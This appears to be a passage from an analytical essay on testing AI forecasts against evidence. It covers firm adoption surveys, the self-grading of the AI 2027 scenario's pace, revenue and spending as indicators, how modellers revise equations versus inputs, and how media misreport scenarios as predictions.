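| Mid-2028 | 15.0% | 23.6% | 33.0% |
| Mid-2029 | 18.2% | 34.0% | 50.8% |
| Start of 2030 | 20.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |

Adoption differs little between the scenarios at first because even fast growth adds few percentage points to a small starting share. By the end of 2027, the modest and extreme scenarios are 11.7 points apart, less than a third of their eventual 40-point gap. Korinek and colleagues write that "almost all of the divergence comes after 2027", which slightly overstates how much of the divergence in adoption comes that late.

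GDP growth is another possible indicator. With unemployment left out, the model's approximate equations give growth of about 2.2, 3 and 5 per cent over the year to mid-2027. Growth of 5 per cent would be hard to explain without AI, but a burst of data-centre construction could easily raise growth from 2.2 to 3 per cent.

### Can a survey of firms tell them apart?

No official survey measures adoption as the model defines it, but the US Census Bureau's survey can serve as a substitute. In that survey, 18 per cent of firms used AI in late 2025. If that share rises in proportion to adoption in the model, the three scenarios imply that about 22, 28 and 34 per cent of firms will use AI by mid-2027.

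The wording of the survey question matters more than sampling error. In a simple random sample of 10,000 firms, chance would move a result near 20 per cent by about 0.8 points either way. In late 2025, workers at 23 per cent of firms used generative AI in their own tasks, 5 points more than the share of firms that reported using AI. Switching to the question about workers' tasks would raise the result by nearly as much as the 6-point gap between the modest and substantial scenarios. Counting firms also misses any increase in use at firms that already have AI.

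The starting value may be wrong too. If true adoption in mid-2026 was 12 per cent instead of 10, growth at the modest scenario's rate would take it to 14.7 per cent a year later. Even a perfect measurement would then be closer to the substantial scenario's figure.

Suppose these problems together give the adoption estimate a typical error of 3 points, and either the modest or the substantial scenario is correct. Choosing the scenario closer to the estimate would be wrong 29 per cent of the time in mid-2027, but only 8 per cent of the time in mid-2028. So a modeller who wants to drop one of the scenarios should wait for the mid-2028 estimate, and should decide beforehand what result would be enough. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) sets such criteria for a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as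 on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to grade, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict.

### The grading of AI 2027

Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project have graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing each number in it with what happened. They express the result as a pace, where 1 means progress is on schedule and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

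The average hides large differences:

- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion.
- The most valuable AI company went from $300 billion to $500 billion in two months in the story. OpenAI took about six, roughly a third of the pace.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, was supposed to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 per cent, a fifth of the predicted gain.

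The 65 per cent figure also depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58 to 66 per cent. They had a good reason to use categories, since they are less sure what a given amount of computing power can achieve than how much there will be. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75 per cent, and taking their median, which is also reasonable, gives 84 per cent.

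One grade also depends on the version of the prediction used. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete has grown 1.04 times as fast as in a central path from the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the first published curve, which contained an error.

The AI Futures Project uses the measured pace of progress to shift the scenario's dates. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence (far surpassing the best people at almost all mental work) during 2027. That period begins about 21 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project estimates mid-2028. The calculation assumes that events are following the same path more slowly, which is hard to reconcile with revenue being ahead of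 schedule and benchmark scores being far behind.

A critic quoted by Second Thoughts objects that AI's contribution to AI research, the most important factor in the scenario, had reached only 17 per cent of its predicted value. The 65 per cent figure came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The AI Futures Project says the research figure is low mainly because the project has lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping with research in early 2025.

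In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70 and 90 per cent, and Kokotajlo uses 75. The update used a different set of predictions, so the increase doesn't show that progress had sped up. It left out the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 computing predictions.

Predictions can become less accurate the further ahead they reach, as with Kokotajlo's older scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). According to *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), 7 of the scenario's 9 predictions for 2022 were completely correct, as were 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. One reader made these judgments, and most of the predictions were in words rather than numbers, so the counts are less precise than they look.

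People also have to agree on what an indicator means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far away, because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it. A high score would give that person no reason to change their forecast for human-level AI.

### Revenue as a marker

Revenue shows what customers will pay for AI, and companies report it often. Lifland and colleagues now use it as one of three ways to estimate when an "automated coder" will arrive. They define this as AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

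They found that the leading AI developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

revenue = starting revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15).

They then guess how much the leading company will earn when the automated coder arrives, and calculate the index score and the date at which revenue reaches that level. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, which implies that revenue grows tenfold a year. They expect growth to slow soon and use a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, revenue takes 15 months to increase tenfold instead of 12.

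Revenue can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. A company can sell more of the same product by moving computing power from research to serving customers, and higher margins have a similar effect. The authors give more weight to extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because they have a clearer idea of the speed-up an automated coder would bring than of the revenue it would bring.

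*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Kokotajlo's inputs gave nearly the same date with all three methods, the third of which is based on the length of coding tasks. He says this makes him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. All three methods also feed into the same model of how quickly computing power and software improve.

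AI companies' revenue has recently grown faster than in *AI 2027*, in which the leading company reaches $55 billion a year in 2026. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that OpenAI's run rate rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August. Anthropic's reportedly reached $60 billion in July. That $60 billion is only about 0.2 per cent of US GDP, so AI companies' revenue can exceed a scenario's forecast long before it is much evidence about growth in the whole economy.

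### GATE and spending forecasts

In *GATE*'s default run, the world invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025. The five companies in Wachter and Wachter's study had capital expenditure of $381 billion that year, or 1.5 per cent of the $25 trillion, and were expected to spend about $755 billion in 2026, or 3 per cent. World growth in both years was far below the 23 per cent that the run reaches in 2027. If the five companies kept doubling their spending every year, their annual spending would reach about $25 trillion in 2031.

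The shortfall doesn't test the equations that turn computing power into automated tasks and output, because the investment those equations start from never happened.

Forecasts of capital expenditure, by contrast, have been too low. In 2025 Bain estimated that meeting demand for computing would require about $500 billion a year by 2030. The four largest spenders expect to spend around $725 billion in 2026. If 65 per cent of that is for AI, they will come within about $30 billion of Bain's 2030 figure four years early. Seven companies also roughly tripled their spending plans for 2025 to 2030 within a year. These figures are a reason to raise a model's spending inputs, but not evidence that the spending will pay off.

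### Revising the model

When events differ from a scenario, the modeller has to work out whether the inputs or the equations were wrong. One test is to run the original equations with the measured inputs. If the result matches what happened, only the inputs need to change. If it doesn't, the equations are wrong or leave something out.

The substantial scenario implies that AI will have raised productivity by 1.3 per cent by mid-2028. Suppose economists find a gain of only 0.5 per cent, although adoption and the range of tasks AI can affect are as expected. Under the scenario's equations, that result implies a log gain per task of 0.16 instead of 0.41. If new trials also find a gain per task near 0.16, the modeller should lower the scenario's figure. If they still find 0.41, something outside the formula must be offsetting the savings, such as time spent checking AI's work.

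The test is less clear-cut in practice because nobody can observe how much productivity would have grown without AI. Economists would have to estimate it, and an error of half a percentage point could reverse the result.

The AI Futures Project has published its revisions with dates and reasons. The table shows how Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder has changed since the project replaced its first model.

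| Date | Main change | What changed | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New model, with less help from AI before coding is fully automated | Equations | 3 to 5 years later than in the old model |
| April 2026 | Task length doubles every 4 months instead of 5.5; required length cut from 3 years to 1 | Numbers | From late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Programmer speed-up and revenue added as methods | Equations and numbers | To November 2027 |

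The first change, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), moved the date more than either of the two changes in April. The April changes rest on different kinds of evidence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the doubling time for task length because of new measurements of task length. Kokotajlo cut the required task length because a new Claude model impressed him. With a constant doubling time of four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

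The old version should stay available so that others can see how surprising the new evidence is. Dated copies of the August forecasts made this possible in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold, which puts the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

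One response was to keep the old equations and input ranges but use only the simulated runs that matched the new estimate. In those runs, the median date for an AI that can replace a company's human researchers is February 2027. The date is later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. This method is transparent, but very few runs match, so the result depends on unusual combinations of inputs. It also treats a rough estimate as a measurement, even though METR would not have been surprised by any overall pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

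The forecasters looked for errors in both the numbers and the equations but reached no strong conclusion. They all now expect such an AI in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance somewhat below 50 per cent, and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks much of the revision was overdue, because AI companies had already been reporting faster progress.

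### Scenarios reported as predictions

In October 2026, Jack Clark said at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI spread through the economy in the coming year. He was describing the extreme scenario in Anthropic's model. The authors do not assign that scenario a probability. Financial Express led its report with the figure and explained further down that it was not a prediction.

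Clark's condition was much simpler than the model's. Even in the extreme scenario, adoption reaches 19 per cent by mid-2027, and the result also depends on what AI can do, how much it saves and how much new capital companies can build. The newspaper wrote that AI would perform almost all knowledge-based tasks, but in the model it performs about half of cognitive work, because AI can do or help with 80 per cent of that work and people use it for 60 per cent of that share.

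The headline figure also makes AI's contribution look larger than it is. The modest and substantial scenarios give $34.1 trillion and $36.3 trillion, compared with about $33.5 trillion without AI. It would be more accurate to say that US GDP could be a third larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, if AI did half of all cognitive work and more than doubled productivity on it. Readers could then watch for those two conditions.

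Similarly, Ege Erdil had to explain that he did not personally predict the 30 per cent growth in *GATE*.

*AI 2027* is easier to mistake for a forecast, because it tells one story and has a year in its title. Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best programmers was 2030, while the story has one in March 2027. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, that AI would arrive around March 2028, still earlier than Lifland's median. A reader who took the story as his prediction would wrongly conclude that progress had been slower than he expected.
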